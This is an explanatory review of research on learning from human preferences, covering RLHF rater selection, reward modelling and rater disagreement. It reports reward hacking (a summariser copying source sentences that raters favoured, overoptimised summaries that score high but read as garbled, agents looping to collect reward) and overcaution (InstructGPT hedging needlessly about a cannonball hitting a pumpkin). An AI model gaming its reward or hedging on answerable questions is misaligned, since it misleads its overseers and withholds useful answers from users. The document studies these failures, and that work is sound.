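Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people often do not prefer the clip with the higher partial return. They imagine two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is heading straight for the wall but has not yet hit it. In the second, it avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher partial return, because the scrape reduces the reward and the crash has not happened yet. Most people would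 probably still prefer the second clip.

Their alternative is to score a clip by its regret, which measures how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best ones. In a task without chance events, the regret of a clip σ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\Big[\sum_{t\in\sigma} r_t+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big]$$

Here V* is the highest return the agent can still earn from a given state. Regret is zero if every decision in the clip was optimal, and positive otherwise. In the regret model, the formula is the same as before, but people tend to prefer the clip with less regret.

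A delivery game that Knox and colleagues built for their experiments allows a comparison in numbers. A van earns 50 points for reaching its destination. Each earlier move costs 1 point, unless the van enters a square with a coin, which cancels the cost and stays in place. Suppose that the van is five moves from the destination, so the best it can do is 50 − 4 = 46. In one clip, it drives two squares towards the destination. In the other, it drives two squares the wrong way, over two coins:

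| | Towards the destination | Away, over two coins |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in the clip | −2 | 0 |
| Best possible reward afterwards | 48 | 45 |
| Sum of the two | 46 | 45 |
| Regret | 0 | 1 |

The partial-return model predicts that 88% of people will choose the van that drives away, while the regret model predicts that 73% will choose the van that drives towards the destination. If people choose by regret and the algorithm assumes partial return, it will infer from their answers that coins are worth less than they are, or that driving towards the destination is a reward in itself.

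The difference is larger when outcomes depend on chance. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high partial return, but buying the ticket was still a bad decision. The general version of regret therefore uses an action's expected return rather than its actual outcome.

### How people actually choose

Knox and colleagues taught Mechanical Turk workers the rules and rewards of the delivery game, then asked each to compare 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers removed the answers of anyone who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred running into a sheep, which carries a 50-point penalty. This left 1,812 choices from 50 people.

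The regret model fitted these choices better, with an average prediction error of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These errors correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% assigned to the answer a worker chose. Both models therefore left most of the variation unexplained. Some of this was unavoidable because workers could also call two clips equal, and neither model can predict a tie better than guessing does.

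Both models produced agents that played almost perfectly when they had enough choices to learn from, but with fewer choices, the regret model did so more often than the partial-return model. Knox and colleagues had collected some of the comparisons specifically to improve the partial-return model's performance. Without those comparisons, its agents did worse than a van that moved at random.

Under the partial-return model, comparing clips of equal length cannot reveal a constant added to every step, because the comparisons show only differences in reward. But if each move earns 2 extra points, a move that used to lose 1 point now earns 1, and the van does best by never arriving. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by making every run equally long, although their stated reason was that an early ending would give the agent a clue about the task. Comparisons based on regret can reveal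 such a constant, because a change that makes it best to avoid the destination also changes which decisions are good.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the case in which people choose by regret and the algorithm interprets their choices as partial return. The algorithm then learns each action's advantage relative to the best one available, which is 0 for an optimal move and negative for any other. An agent that maximises exactly these values will still drive well. However, here too, comparisons between equal-length clips don't determine the constant added to every move's value. If that constant is high enough, every move earns points and the van can keep collecting reward by driving in a loop, even though the raters judged each decision correctly.

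### Training people to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to reduce this mismatch by changing how people answer, rather than by finding a better model of how they choose, which is the usual response. They used the delivery game again and tested three ways of steering people towards either partial return or regret.

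In one experiment, the screen showed each clip's partial return or regret next to it. This is impossible in practice, because calculating either quantity requires the reward that the comparisons are meant to reveal, but it shows how far people can be steered. In another experiment, people learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised using it with feedback. Those trained on partial return, for example, then had to say which path had "the highest score so far".

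The simplest experiment changed only the wording of the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage people to judge by partial return, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage them to judge by regret.

The table shows how often people's choices agreed with each model, without and with the attempt to steer them towards it:

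| Method | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the figures | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Training | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Training, then a different game | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Rewording the question | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

People who received no steering agreed more often with regret in all four experiments, which supports the earlier finding by Knox and colleagues. Their high agreement also left less room for steering to increase it. Training people to use regret had no effect when they had to apply it in a new game about a spaceship. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, since these participants found it harder to stay focused than those who had learned the simpler rule.

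Better agreement with the model did not always produce a better reward function. People trained to judge by partial return followed that rule much more closely than the control group, but agents trained on their answers in the same game did comparatively poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the problem of the undetected constant. They conclude that all the training led to better reward functions, but this case is an exception.

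The participants also had doubts about the rule, so people can evidently learn to answer by a rule that they find only moderately convincing. When asked how often they agreed that the path with the higher score so far was better, they averaged 4.2 on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The group trained on regret averaged 6.3 for its own rule.

The training and wording experiments had only nine or ten people per group, and the statistical tests treated each person's answers, up to 50, as separate evidence. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also replaced Prolific participants who failed checks on understanding and attention, 19 of 49 in the main training experiment and 33 of 60 in the wording experiment. A developer who kept everyone's answers could expect worse results. Only 1 of 11 people failed the checks after training for regret, compared with 9 of 19 in each of the other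 two groups, so this training may also have taught people the game better.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues intend their methods to change how people express what they want without changing what they want. Their experiments cannot test this, because all the participants learned the game's rewards from the researchers. Raters who bring their own values to a task might start to judge by whatever the question emphasises. The choice of preference model matters less for most chatbots, because their runs have only one step, and the differences between the models largely disappear in that case.

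### A crowd that suggests where to explore

An agent that maximises a learned reward will also pursue the mistakes in it, whichever model of human choice produced them. In *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023) avoid this by using people's answers only to decide where a robot should explore. Their method, HuGE (Human Guided Exploration), has two parts that learn separately.

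One part is the goal selector. People see two situations that the robot has reached, along with a picture of the goal, and pick the situation that is closer to it. From these comparisons, the selector learns an estimated distance f to the goal, again with a Bradley–Terry model. It then picks a situation for the robot to return to. The probability of picking situation b when the goal is g is

$$P(b\mid g)=\frac{e^{-\alpha f(b,g)}}{\sum_{b'}e^{-\alpha f(b',g)}}$$

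where the sum covers all situations the robot has reached, and α sets how much to trust the estimates. Suppose the robot has reached only two, with estimated distances of 1 and 3. With α = 1, the selector picks the closer one 88% of the time. With α = 0, it ignores people's answers and picks each half the time. The robot goes to the chosen situation, tries random actions from there, and adds whatever new situations it reaches to the list.

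The other part, the policy, learns how to get from one situation to another through a technique called hindsight relabelling. Suppose a robot sets out to open a cabinet and opens the microwave by accident. The recording is a failed attempt at the cabinet but a correct example of how to open the microwave, so the system relabels it accordingly and trains the policy to imitate it. This step uses no human judgements because the recording shows where the robot ended up.

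Wrong answers therefore slow the robot's learning. If people got the two situations in the example backwards, the robot would start from the better one 12% of the time instead of 88%, and it would need many more attempts to reach the goal. But the wrong situation would not become its goal, and it could not collect reward by going round in circles. Once it has reached the real goal, it can learn the route from its own recordings.

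Torne and colleagues tested this by adding random errors to simulated answers in a small world of four rooms. The robot took longer as the errors increased but still found the goal. It also succeeded when the answers stopped before it had reached the last room. Random errors are easier to overcome than errors everyone shares. If everyone preferred the same dead end in a much larger world, the robot might still explore elsewhere, but it could take impractically long.

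### The kitchen experiment

In the crowd test, 109 people in 13 countries guided a simulated robot arm that had to open a sliding cabinet, a microwave and a hinged cabinet, in that order. They could take part at any time on a phone or a computer. Torne and colleagues suggested that each person compare 30 pairs of images, which took less than two minutes on average. They collected 2,678 answers.

The robot learned the task, and did better with the crowd's answers than with synthetic answers based on a simple distance formula. It also did better than with answers from four people. Torne and colleagues take this to suggest that a wider variety of raters does no harm. But the crowd gave about 60% more answers than the four people, who gave 1,670, and the extra answers could explain the difference.

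The participants were unpaid acquaintances of the researchers' collaborators, and nearly three-quarters had a college or graduate degree. They had less reason to rush than paid workers, and perhaps more goodwill. The experiment shows that HuGE can work when many people each answer a few questions, but it did not test how HuGE handles the careless or dishonest answers that a paid platform can attract.

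Torne and colleagues also compared HuGE with a method like that of Christiano and colleagues, in which the agent maximises a reward learned from comparisons. HuGE did better across six simulated tasks. In one of them, block stacking, its average remaining distance from the goal was 0.0, compared with 6.5 for the other method. But the answers in this comparison were synthetic. Torne and colleagues did not train a reward-maximising agent on the crowd's answers, so it is unclear how much the crowd's mistakes would have harmed its performance.

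HuGE also worked on a real robot arm, which learned to move objects and to draw the letter U. According to MIT EECS's news article *New method uses crowdsourced feedback to help train robots*, the 109 people supplied the feedback for these tests. But according to the paper, a single annotator gave about 130 answers for one task and 150 for the other. The robot also started from five imperfect demonstrations of each task.

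### A goal that someone else has to supply

HuGE is robust to wrong answers because a designer, not the crowd, sets the objective, and has to specify it in advance as a situation the robot can reach, such as three open doors or a finished drawing. The method of Christiano and colleagues needs no such target, so their raters could teach ways of moving, such as backflips for a robot or keeping level with the traffic for a car.

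The crowd also cannot correct a mistake in the specified goal. If the goal is three open doors, a robot that breaks a plate while opening them has still succeeded. People comparing images might prefer the ones with the plate intact, but their answers would affect only where the robot explores. The designer would have to include the intact plate in the goal for it to count.

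## Hired raters comparing summaries and chatbot answers

Christiano and colleagues could tell their contractors in a sentence what to look for, such as a robot moving to the right, but a good summary is much harder to describe so briefly. When OpenAI researchers applied the same method to text in 2019, raters apparently judged summaries by a quick check, and the model learned to pass it. The researchers then changed how they recruited, instructed and supervised raters, and raters and researchers agreed far more often. Later projects disagreed about whether raters should agree with researchers.

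### A summariser that learned to copy

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on four tasks: continuing a story in a happy tone, continuing a story with vivid description, summarising news articles, and summarising Reddit posts. Raters from the labelling company Scale AI read four outputs at a time and picked the best.

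In the two style tasks, raters preferred the model trained on 5,000 choices to the original model. They chose its continuation 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description.

The results looked even better for summaries, for which the researchers collected 60,000 choices per task. Raters preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. Ziegler and colleagues were suspicious and checked the summaries. The model had copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. Raters even preferred the first three sentences of the text to the model's summary, by 55% to 45% on Reddit and 60% to 40% on news.

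A sentence copied from an article usually stays true. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found that 26 of the copied summaries were accurate on Reddit and 29 on news, compared with 8 and 19 from a model trained to imitate human-written summaries. That model's errors often came from swapping names or merging sentences wrongly. Raters were instructed to penalise information that was not in the text, and the instructions did not mention copying, so a rater who followed them had some reason to favour copied sentences.

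But accuracy does not explain why raters also preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some raters mainly checked for copying, which is a fast way to confirm that a summary is accurate. If so, the reward model would have learned this shortcut as well as the raters' judgement of the summaries.

### What the agreement rates revealed

To measure the quality of the ratings, two of the researchers judged 100 questions per task that five raters had also answered. With four options, guessing would produce 25% agreement:

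| Agreement between | Happy continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters | 38% | 46% |
| A rater and a researcher | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

On happy continuations, raters agreed with the researchers slightly more often than with each other, as one would expect if their mistakes were mostly random. On summaries, they agreed with each other more often than with the researchers. A shared shortcut would produce this pattern, although the margins of error are wide enough for the difference to be chance. (The paper's text gives 46% for raters and researchers on summaries, but its detailed table gives 38%.)

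Scale's quality checks were poorly suited to catching a shared shortcut. The company mixed in test questions on which several trusted raters had agreed, and removed freelancers who did badly on them. If the trusted raters had used the shortcut too, freelancers who used it would have passed. Scale did sometimes check answers against the researchers' own, but the researchers were retraining the reward model as answers arrived, so some of a poor rater's answers could have been used in training before anyone identified the rater.

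### Recruitment, instructions, pay and monitoring

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, set out to close the gap between the quality they wanted and the quality raters were judging. They collected about 65,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, now with two options instead of four, and changed almost every part of the process:

| Change | Problem it addressed |
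|---|---|
| New raters did paid training and saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only those who agreed often enough and worked fast enough stayed. | Raters and researchers had different ideas of a good summary. |
| The researchers did the task themselves, discussed disagreements with a few raters, and only then wrote detailed instructions. | Short instructions left out things the researchers cared about. |
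| Raters wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the post. | Someone who already knows the story may not notice that a summary is unclear. |
| Raters answered large batches, and the researchers retrained the models between batches. | Bad answers reached the reward model before anyone noticed them. |
| Between 10% and 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, and raters received feedback on disagreements. | Researchers could not tell who was drifting or misunderstanding the task. |

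The new instructions listed six qualities (essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style) and gave more weight to those at the top of the list. Raters earned an hourly wage regardless of how many comparisons they completed, which reduced the incentive to take shortcuts. But they had to reach a minimum speed to pass the training, which must have kept some of the pressure to rush.

Raters could also ask questions in a shared chat room, attend office hours and discuss disagreements in video calls. An accident in the earlier project shows another use for such contact. A programming error had reversed the sign of the reward, so the model was learning to write whatever raters liked least. The instructions told raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon produced nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. Ziegler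 and colleagues concluded that any rater should be able to stop a training run.

### Did the changes work?

The agreement rates in the two projects are not directly comparable, because guessing succeeds 25% of the time with four options and 50% with two. The figures in brackets therefore place each rate on a scale from guessing (0%) to perfect agreement (100%):

| Agreement on Reddit summaries | 2019, four options | 2020, two options |
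|---|---|---|
| A rater and a researcher | 38% (17%) | 77% (54%) |
| Two researchers | 61% (48%) | 73% (46%) |
| Two raters | 46% (28%) | 69% (37%) |

On this scale, agreement among researchers hardly changed, so the task was probably about as ambiguous as before. Agreement between raters and researchers tripled, reaching the level of agreement among researchers. The 2020 figures come from comparisons of summaries written by one small model and exclude answers in which someone expressed indifference. Across all the training data, Stiennon and colleagues estimate that raters and researchers agreed 73% of the time.

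Raters now agreed with researchers more often than with each other, which suggests that most of the remaining errors were random. Consistent with this, taking the most common of three answers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77% on pairs that enough raters had judged. The project still bought only one answer for most pairs so that it could cover more of them. Attempts to clean the data generally made the reward model less accurate, and removing the raters who agreed least with the researchers did not help.

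Training on the comparisons also improved the summaries. Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model about ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries. Raters still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on the comparisons about 65% of the time, after a correction for their greater length. That model also copied slightly less from the posts than a model of the same size trained by imitation.

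Better raters may not be the only reason the copying stopped. Stiennon and colleagues started reinforcement learning from a model already trained to imitate human summaries. When Ziegler and colleagues had tried this starting point with their own raters, the share of sentences copied whole from Reddit posts fell from 71% to 6%. In 80% of cases, however, those raters preferred the model that copied more. The two projects also used models of very different sizes, and no experiment changed only the raters.

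Even good ratings can produce a reward model with biases of its own. In one test, raters edited summaries to improve them, and other people judged the results. When an edit made the summary shorter, people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. The reward model was therefore more biased towards longer summaries than the people whose ratings it was trained on.

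### Higher scores, worse summaries

An agent trained on the reward model can exploit such errors. To see how far this could go, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarisers on an earlier version of the reward model, varying the penalty for drifting away from the starting model. With a penalty of 0.10 per unit of drift, a phrase that raises the score by 0.5 increases the total reward as long as it adds less than 5 units of drift. With a penalty of 0.05, the limit is 10 units.

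Drift is the average logarithm of how much likelier the new model is than the old one to write the summaries it produces. Three of the project's summarisers show how quickly it grows when the price falls:

| Price of drift | Resulting drift | How much likelier its summaries typically became |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.8 | About 45 times |
| 0.07 | 9.4 | About 12,000 times |
| 0.05 | 19.0 | About 180 million times |

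When the agent was lightly trained in this way, raters liked its summaries more as the predicted reward rose. With heavier training, the predicted reward kept rising but raters liked the summaries less. Eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preferences. This is called overoptimisation, and it happens when the agent learns to produce summaries for which the reward model's predictions no longer hold.

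Stiennon and colleagues published samples from a summariser with a drift of 250. Its summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics began, "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" In nearly all the samples, someone "stubbornly" does something, this is "negatively effecting" some part of life, and the summary ends with a misspelt plea for help.

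Tests on a later reward model of the same size suggest where the plea came from. The researchers took posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where posters were not asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the human-written summaries. The reward model scored the summaries higher with the question about two-thirds of the time. Roughly two-thirds of the training posts were about relationships, and many of these did ask for advice. Good summaries of those posts would often have ended with a question, so the reward model could have learned to reward the question itself.

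The raters had never seen anything like the garbled summaries, so the reward model could not learn from their answers how bad such summaries were. As with the Pong agent, collecting new comparisons as the agent changes can correct this. The final reward model's training data included more than 8,000 comparisons between summaries from agents trained using the previous reward model.

How far a summariser can drift before quality falls depends on the method. An alternative to further training is to have the summariser write many summaries and keep the one with the highest score. Choosing the best of 512 produces a drift of only 5.2. Stiennon and colleagues found that, at the same average reward, this method and reinforcement learning gave summaries of similar quality, although reinforcement learning had drifted further. A fixed limit on drift is therefore not a reliable safety margin for every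 method. The problem also occurs with rewards that aren't learned from people. When the researchers optimised ROUGE, a standard formula that counts the words a summary shares with a reference, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the learned reward.

Later work kept the penalty on drift and found some of its limits. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it for InstructGPT to reduce overoptimisation. Training had made the model worse at some standard language tests. Raising the penalty significantly reduced the reward and did not fully restore performance on two of those tests. Mixing ordinary text prediction into the training worked better.

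InstructGPT could also hedge too much, a fault that neither the penalty nor more comparisons of the same kind would likely fix. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied at length that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues had instructed raters to reward epistemic humility, or openness about uncertainty, and suspect that this led raters to favour answers that hedged. If so, the reward model had correctly learned what the raters rewarded, and the fault came from the instructions.

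### Selecting raters who agree, or letting them decide

Stiennon and colleagues defined their task as producing summaries that were as good as possible in their own judgement. They hired raters because they could not make enough comparisons themselves. A chatbot answers questions about almost anything, so raters can disagree more about what a good answer is. Two projects from 2022 handled this in opposite ways.

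Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly for how often they agreed with the researchers. They used 75% agreement as a guideline, not a strict cutoff. They also tested how well applicants recognised and responded to sensitive content. Once hired, raters received detailed instructions and could ask the researchers about difficult cases in a chat room. The researchers acknowledged that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as well as the raters'.

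The selected raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group from the same suppliers, hired without the screening test, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, so by this measure screening did not produce a more consistent group. These rates do not measure how closely either group agreed with the researchers.

The unscreened group preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the selected raters did. Reward models also carried over well to new raters. When Ouyang and colleagues trained them on four-fifths of the raters, the models predicted the choices of the remaining fifth 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the raters in the training set, so they had evidently learned more than the tastes of a few individuals. But all these raters came from the same suppliers, so the results are weak evidence about people those companies would not hire.

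The researchers also deliberately gave raters different priorities in training and in the final evaluation. During training, raters had to put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request was potentially harmful. In the final evaluation, they had to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because the researchers cared most about these. The reward was therefore misspecified by the researchers' own standard. As a result, the finished model usually followed harmful instructions. When asked to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

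In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic gave crowdworkers much more freedom, mostly letting them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Workers chatted with a model and picked the more helpful and honest of two replies, or the more harmful one when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers gave some guidance, including that lying is not helpful.

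Bai and colleagues selected workers mainly for the variety and sophistication of their conversations, because they thought people who wrote well would also judge well. They did not filter workers by agreement. When they checked afterwards, crowdworkers and researchers agreed about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues call poor. Random guessing between two options would produce 50% agreement, so 63% is about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

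The closer comparison for the 63% is the 77% agreement between raters and researchers in the 2020 summary project. InstructGPT's 72.6% is not directly comparable because it measures agreement among raters. Part of the gap between 63% and 77% probably comes from the task, because people can disagree about more in an open-ended conversation than in a summary of under 50 words. Whether 63% is a bad result is also debatable, because workers who are free to decide what "helpful" means are not necessarily wrong when they disagree with a researcher.

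### Three meanings of disagreement

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers rarely make clear what raters' judgements are for. Under the extension model, raters apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for. Under the evidence model, raters provide information about something independent of the designers, either a fact or what a community thinks. Under the authority model, raters have a right to decide because they represent the people the system will affect. Each model calls for different raters and a different response when they disagree.

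Raters disagreed about one pair of summaries in Stiennon and colleagues' data. Both summarized a Reddit post by a woman who was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. Her mother had left when she was 14, and she was afraid of crying in front of her future mother-in-law, who was coming to help. She was also having trouble with her bridal party. Summary A said that she had doubts about trying on dresses and about whether her bridal party could get things done. Summary B said only that she thought she would cry and offend her mother-in-law. Four raters chose A and three chose B.

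Under the extension model, the right answer is whatever the researchers would choose, and they can overrule all seven raters. Their instructions put essence above accuracy, which favours A. But in their published comment they criticise both summaries without naming a winner. They fault A because the woman never says she has doubts about trying on dresses, and B because it misses the main point. Researchers agreed with each other only about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, but about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. For a pair like this, the researchers may have to discuss the summaries and reach a shared judgement before raters can extend it.

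If the votes are evidence about a fact, their weight depends on how reliable the raters are. Suppose that one summary really is better, that each rater independently has a 70% chance of recognising it, and that both summaries were equally likely to be the better one beforehand. Six of the seven votes then cancel out, and the probability that A is better is

$$\frac{0.7^4\times 0.3^3}{0.7^4\times 0.3^3+0.7^3\times 0.3^4}=0.7$$

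So seven raters who split four to three are no more informative than one. A narrower question would help more, such as whether summary A contains anything that is not in the post. That question has a correct answer, so one careful reader who points to the unsupported statement should outweigh four who overlooked it.

The votes could instead be evidence about what readers in general prefer. In that case, the best estimate is that 57% prefer A, and recording only that A won would lose the information that many readers disagree. Seven votes are also far too few to estimate that share precisely, since they are compatible with a true share anywhere from about 18% to 90%. The raters would have to be typical readers, which is less likely if they were chosen for their agreement with researchers.

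Under the authority model, A wins because it has the majority, even if no correct answer exists. Coyne says this requires that the raters be a random or representative sample of the population and that the company have agreed to be bound by their judgments. Neither condition held for Stiennon and colleagues' raters. They had passed a test of agreement with the researchers, who kept the right to dismiss them. Among those who answered a voluntary survey, 45% were American and 30% Filipino.

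### Which model for which question

Coyne classifies the Ziegler, Stiennon and Ouyang projects as extension and the Bai project as evidence, partly because Bai and colleagues hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd". The Bai classification is less certain, because letting workers interpret a word as they see fit could also be a way of letting them decide what it should mean.

The projects also mixed the models of the rater's role. Bai and colleagues discussed difficult cases with workers in a chat channel, which brought the researchers' views into supposedly independent judgements. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". According to Coyne, this instruction did not make clear whether raters should apply company policy, community standards or their own opinion. If different raters apply different standards, the reward model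 learns a mixture that nobody intended. Coyne suggests that this confusion may partly explain low agreement, but does not test the idea.

Another risk is that a company will say it followed the crowd when it controlled the answers. Coyne compares this to laundering, because the company appears to pass on responsibility for harm while keeping the power to decide.

Coyne proposes splitting the task into separate qualities and using the model that fits each one. Designers could decide the tone of a chatbot themselves and have raters extend that choice. For offensiveness, they would need evidence of what a community finds offensive. Whether a medication dose is correct is a matter of fact, so they should look for raters with relevant knowledge. Coyne recommends giving a representative group real authority over how the chatbot handles political controversies.

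*Safe RLHF* (2023) provides some evidence that splitting a rating task makes it easier. When crowdworkers gave one overall preference between two answers, they agreed with each other 61.7% of the time. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, and they also agreed more often with the researchers. These gains are modest, and higher agreement alone does not show that the judgments are more valid.

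When raters judge helpfulness and safety separately, someone also still has to make the hardest part of the overall judgement, which is how much helpfulness to give up for safety. In *Safe RLHF*, the developers adjust this balance during training, which makes the trade-off explicit and moves it from the crowd to them. Coyne acknowledges that splitting the task does not settle how to resolve such conflicts, and suggests asking which of the three models should apply to the trade-off.

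### General raters in 2025 and 2026

Developers still pay people to judge answers, but they increasingly combine general raters with specialists, AI judges and automatic checks. Coyne describes RLHF as the dominant way to train on preferences in 2026 and feedback from AI models as a major new trend. In their 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues treat AI feedback and verifiable rewards (those based on automatic checks of an answer) as extensions of RLHF.

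None of this shows how much of a current chatbot's reward comes from general raters. The labour market offers only indirect evidence. Mercor's hiring in 2025 and its pay rates show demand for both simple and specialist work, but not how much companies bought of each.

Automatic checks and specialists can replace crowd raters for different kinds of questions. An automatic check can confirm the answer to a calculation or run a program against tests, which provides a standard independent of the crowd. It is little help in judging whether a reply is tactful. A specialist can judge a medication dose that a general rater could only guess at, but does not necessarily know better than other raters what the public finds offensive.

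AI judges are a more direct alternative to general raters, because they can judge any answer cheaply. Early studies that Coyne cites found that AI feedback performed about as well as human feedback on benchmarks, or better. In Constitutional AI, one version of this approach, developers write a set of principles and a language model uses them to judge answers. These principles are usually more specific than an instruction such as "avoid harmfulness", so the developers settle more of the definition in advance. The model fills in the rest from what it has learned about how people use words and make moral judgements.

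Replacing raters in this way therefore gives more control over the objective to the people who write the principles, who don't have to be the developers. In Collective Constitutional AI, a representative group from outside the company chooses the principles, and the model applies them to far more answers than the group could read.

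## Raters who score the same answer differently

Raters who disagree with each other may each have a settled opinion, but it is harder to learn what a rater wants if they give the same answer 10 points one time and 100 another. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that such contradictions are common, and that developers should check whether raters have preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. Their headline figures are unreliable because many of the judgements they compared were not repeats of the same question. But studies that did repeat questions also found that many answers change, especially on close calls.

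### Searching for repeats

Ghafouri and colleagues reanalysed two public datasets, both collected on Prolific. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people, most of whom talked to chatbots about subjects they chose. They scored each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the system recorded each score as a number from 1 to 100 that they couldn't see. For *PluriHarms* (2026), Li, Mire and colleagues had 100 people rate, from 0 to 100, how harmful 150 requests to a chatbot were.

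Neither PRISM nor PluriHarms was designed to ask anyone the same question twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental repeats. They used a language model to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They calculated the cosine similarity of pairs of embeddings, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. They kept pairs from PRISM with a similarity of at least 0.9. For PluriHarms they used a threshold of 0.7, because nobody had rated the same request twice.

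A pair counted as inconsistent if one person's two scores were at least 15 points apart, which is roughly one standard deviation of the score differences in both datasets. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

### Four explanations for a changed score

Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 PRISM cases in which one person had given the same reply from the same model clearly different scores. They sorted the cases into four kinds:

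| Kind of response | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no preference | 25 (57%) | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference: the rater forms a preference while answering | 14 (32%) | A noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact: the rater misreads the reply or the task | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the user's words | 47, 1 |
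| Genuine preference that is not yet settled | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person | 63, 85 |

The idea of a non-attitude comes from survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political questions at different times often gave almost unrelated answers. Later researchers found that people without an opinion still answer, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant, and that results change a lot when a survey offers "don't know". A rater who has to score a greeting from 1 to 100 must likewise give an answer, even without an opinion.

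Research on the psychology of decision-making describes "constructed preferences", which people often form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, so wording can affect what they prefer. For example, people choose differently when a treatment is described as having a 90% survival rate than when it is described as having an equivalent 10% mortality rate. Similarly, a rater could find the reply about Kanye West balanced or evasive, depending on what they were thinking about.

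Ghafouri and colleagues would discard non-attitudes, ask better questions where people construct their preferences, and correct the task or screen raters where there are artifacts. They would use only genuine preferences directly for training.

This depends on telling the kinds apart, which the researchers did largely by judging the content. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they could not think of a preference anyone might have about them. The link they report between generic content and non-attitudes therefore follows mostly from their method. They also classified the scores of 89 and 15 for an accurate answer about geocaching as a non-attitude, though a rater who skipped the text on one occasion could have given the same scores. They acknowledge that they could not observe what raters were thinking.

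The researchers chose all 44 cases because the scores conflicted, so the percentages don't measure how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. Only four of the cases involved contested values, which is weak support for the researchers' claim that these failures are common in the value judgements that matter most.

### Pairs that were not repeats

In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had the same prompt, but only 65 had the same reply. A rater who scores different replies differently is doing the job properly. A robustness check in the same paper uses the same similarity threshold but yields 43,933 pairs, 54.9% of them inconsistent. PRISM participants scored two to four replies to most messages and rarely opened two conversations with the same prompt, so most of these pairs must consist of different replies to the same message.

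After the opening exchange, PRISM participants saw two replies from the same model at once, and these could be word for word the same. Some of the identical replies that received different scores may therefore have appeared together rather than on separate occasions. The greeting must have come up on at least two occasions, because it has three scores. Four of the nine PRISM examples in the paper also include a score of exactly 50. If the slider started in the middle, some raters may not have moved it.

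Kirk and colleagues had checked a different set of 44 cases in which one person scored identical replies, usually from closely related models. The median difference was 1 point and the mean was 5.8, so people usually gave identical texts nearly identical scores. Because most of these replies also appeared together, the check does not show whether opinions last.

The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. All 673 comparisons come from seven pairs of requests, and in four of those pairs Ghafouri and colleagues considered one request more harmful than the other. In one of the four, the first request asks how a school records grades and the second asks what personal details it keeps about its pupils. A rater who scored the second request 20 points higher drew the distinction the researchers expected, but this is counted as inconsistent in the headline figure. The paper's detailed results imply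 that about 106 of the 240 inconsistent comparisons were of this kind.

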